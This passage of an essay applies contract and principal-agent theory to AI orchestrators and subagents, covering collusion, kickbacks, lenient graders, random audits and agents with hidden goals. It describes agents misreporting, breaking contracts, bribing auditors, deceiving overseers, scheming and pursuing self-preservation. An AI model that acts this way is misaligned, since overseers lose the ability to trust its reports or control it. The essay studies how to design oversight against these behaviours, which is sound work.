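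A better-informed orchestrator is not always a better supervisor. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues find that a colluding supervisor who knows the agent's cost exactly is useless to the principal, because the supervisor and agent then act as a single party. An orchestrator that has read a subagent's whole context may be close to this case. By contrast, *Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) argues that giving middle managers more discretion can prevent harmful collusion with their workers when managers and workers have different information.

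All these results depend on whether the agents keep their side contracts. In the negotiation trials described earlier, language-model agents broke their contracts when doing so benefited them, which would make bribes unreliable. But copies that care about each other's rewards could collude without bribes.

### Kickbacks

Side contracts also threaten the earlier remedy for double marginalisation, in which the firm pays the subagent and gives the orchestrator 1% of what is left. An extra dollar for the subagent then costs the orchestrator only a cent. Mookherjee warns that managers in this position will be tempted to pad payments to subordinates in return for kickbacks.

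In the 1-dollar feature example, an orchestrator with no limits could promise the subagent the whole dollar and take half of it back, leaving the firm with nothing. If the firm caps the subagent's share at 0.50, the orchestrator does best by taking back about half of that. The subagent then works as if its share were 0.25, and the firm earns about 12.5 cents, the same as when the orchestrator paid the subagent from its own share. The cap limits the firm's loss, but the firm gets the full benefit of the remedy only if it can also block payments from the subagent to the orchestrator.

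### Graders that pass bad work

Subagents can mislead an orchestrator even when no one bribes them. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, about one subagent report in ten was seriously misleading even after training with the marking guide. Many of the misleading claims may have been mistakes rather than lies, but a firm that rewards reports without checking them rewards both.

A lenient grader can cost the firm far more than a slightly wrong share. Suppose the grader recognises all good work but also passes a fraction λ of failed work, and the subagent earns b for each pass. Failure now costs the subagent less, so its effort falls to (1 − λ)·b. The firm also pays for features that don't work. In the example of the 1-dollar feature, the best it can do is:

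| Failed work that the grader passes | Best reward per pass | Chance of real success | Firm earns |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | $0.50 | 50% | 25 cents |
| 10% | $0.49 | 44% | 20 cents |
| 20% | $0.47 | 38% | 14 cents |
| 30% | $0.41 | 29% | 8 cents |
| 50% | none | 0% | 0 |

The effect of favouritism depends on its form. If a grader adds the same number of points to everything its own model writes, effort doesn't change, because the extra points work like a fixed payment. They still distort selection, since a weaker subagent may get the next job. Favouritism that mainly raises the scores of bad work has the effect shown in the table.

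An orchestrator might score a subagent's work leniently because its own reward rises with the score, because it misses the same errors as the subagent, or because it goes easy on other agents. The firm could separate these causes by having the orchestrator score work that is known to be faulty. Some of the work would come from the orchestrator's own model and some from another, and half of each set would be labeled with the name of the model that produced it. The firm would also randomize whether the orchestrator's reward depended on the scores. Distinguishing a 10% pass rate from a 20% one takes about 200 pieces of work in each group.

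### Audits

The firm could check a random sample of claims, as it could with the orchestrator's contract proposals. Suppose an agent earns 50 for an honest report and 60 for an inflated one, but nothing if the firm catches it lying. The agent then earns more on average by lying whenever the chance of being caught is below 1/6, since 60 × 5/6 = 50.

The firm should check the largest claims most often, because deterring a bigger lie takes a higher chance of catching it. For example, an agent that can inflate its pay from 50 to 100 will do so unless the chance of being caught is at least one half. The firm has to check twice as many claims if a check finds only half of the lies. If the agent could also lose 140 saved from earlier jobs, a chance of 1/20 would be enough to deter a smaller lie. Like other penalties, the threat of losing savings works only for agents that still have something to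 lose.

A harsher penalty also makes bribing the auditor more tempting. An agent about to lose 60 would give up almost 60 for the auditor's silence, or almost 200 if its savings were at stake. The auditor should therefore be one the agents cannot bribe. Mookherjee cites a 1993 model by Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée in which an external auditor cross-checks internal auditors who may be colluding with the workers.

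For the invoice firm, an independent grader would be a program or model that the orchestrator can't message and whose reward doesn't rise with the scores it gives. Using a different underlying model from the orchestrator's would also help, although different models still share many errors. The orchestrator knows the code best, so it could suggest which behaviour to test. The firm's software would then run the tests and record the results, so the agents rewarded on those results wouldn't be measuring their own work.

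The firm has a reason to cheat if it keeps the pay that agents forfeit. *Contracting with Third Parties* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) shows that fines paid to a third party can support truthful reporting. This works even if the third party is corruptible, as long as the full group can write the same kinds of contract as any colluding subgroup.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* works out when a second check is worth paying for. An earlier version, Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues' *Clause for Concern*, gives the example of a client who first compiles a program, which is almost free and catches some bad code, and then decides whether to hire a human reviewer.

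The later paper applies this to a provider that might secretly use a cheaper model to answer questions. The data cover 805 prompts and three OpenAI models. A good answer is worth $2 to the client, and the free signal is whether an answer is longer than 250 characters. The best contract pays 3 cents for a long answer without further checks. If the answer is short, human judges compare it with a reference answer, and the contract pays 47 cents if they prefer it. The client keeps $1.00 per answer on average, 14% more than under the best contract that doesn't adapt.

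The second application uses 500 software bugs and six models. The client runs two tests and may then run eight more. If tests are cheap, the client should run the extra eight only when the first two both pass. If tests cost more, it should run the extra eight only when the first two both fail, and above some price it should never run them.

These figures were calculated from benchmark data, and no provider responded to the contracts. The client also runs both checks itself. If the first signal were the orchestrator's own report, a dishonest orchestrator would send whichever report avoided the second check. The firm would therefore need its own first signal, or a chance of random inspection after every report.

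In theory, random inspection leaves the client with no best contract, because it can always cut its costs further by inspecting less often and promising a larger bonus after each inspection. One solution in the paper is to require that inspection never raise the agent's pay. The audit in the example follows this rule, because an honest agent keeps its 50 whether or not the firm checks.

### Agents with hidden goals

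The agents discussed so far misreport to increase their rewards. Rauba and colleagues argue that principal-agent theory also covers scheming, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting information to advance a goal that conflicts with the principal's. They divide scheming into two problems. If an agent secretly works against the principal now, the problem is moral hazard. If it behaves well to gain trust, planning to exploit it later, the problem is adverse selection, in which one side hides what type it is, as a seller might hide that a used car is faulty. Better monitoring and rewards for results address moral hazard, and screening addresses adverse selection.

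The paper has no experiments of its own, but it cites tests in which models deceived the people overseeing them. Its classification is useful because an audit of finished work can't expose an agent that is still behaving well but would misbehave if it had more power. To detect such an agent, the firm needs tests of what it would do with that power, such as the practice jobs described earlier.

The comparison is weaker for contract design. Rauba and colleagues concede that it is unclear what it means for a language model to enter a contract. They suggest treating public deployment as the moment of agreement, so that a model's hiding its type before deployment is adverse selection and hiding its actions afterwards is moral hazard. This doesn't fit a subagent very well, since an orchestrator may create it mid-job and change its instructions several times.

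The firm also needs to know how much the agent values its hidden goal. Suppose the agent in the audit example would gain the equivalent of 500 from a hidden action, on top of the inflated pay of 60, but would get neither if caught. Honest work still earns 50. To deter the agent, the chance of catching it would have to be about 91% instead of 1/6, and the firm couldn't work this out because only the agent knows about the 500.

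Economists might object that AI agents don't maximise a payoff as economic models assume, but Rauba and colleagues reply that developers train them to do so. Elsewhere they argue that training rewards can't be the whole solution, because these haven't stopped models from developing goals of self-preservation. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because if an agent maximises something other than what the developer rewarded, the developer can't calculate how it will respond to a contract.

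Rauba and colleagues also distinguish rules about rewards from rules about which outcomes are possible. Rules of the second kind, such as the earlier limits on access to customer records, depend much less on what an agent wants or what the orchestrator offers it. They mostly treat the orchestrator as the principal, but the orchestrator may have hidden goals too. If it can both set the subagents' rewards and grant them access, it can get them to work toward those goals. The developer should therefore control access, even if the orchestrator is allowed to choose the rewards.
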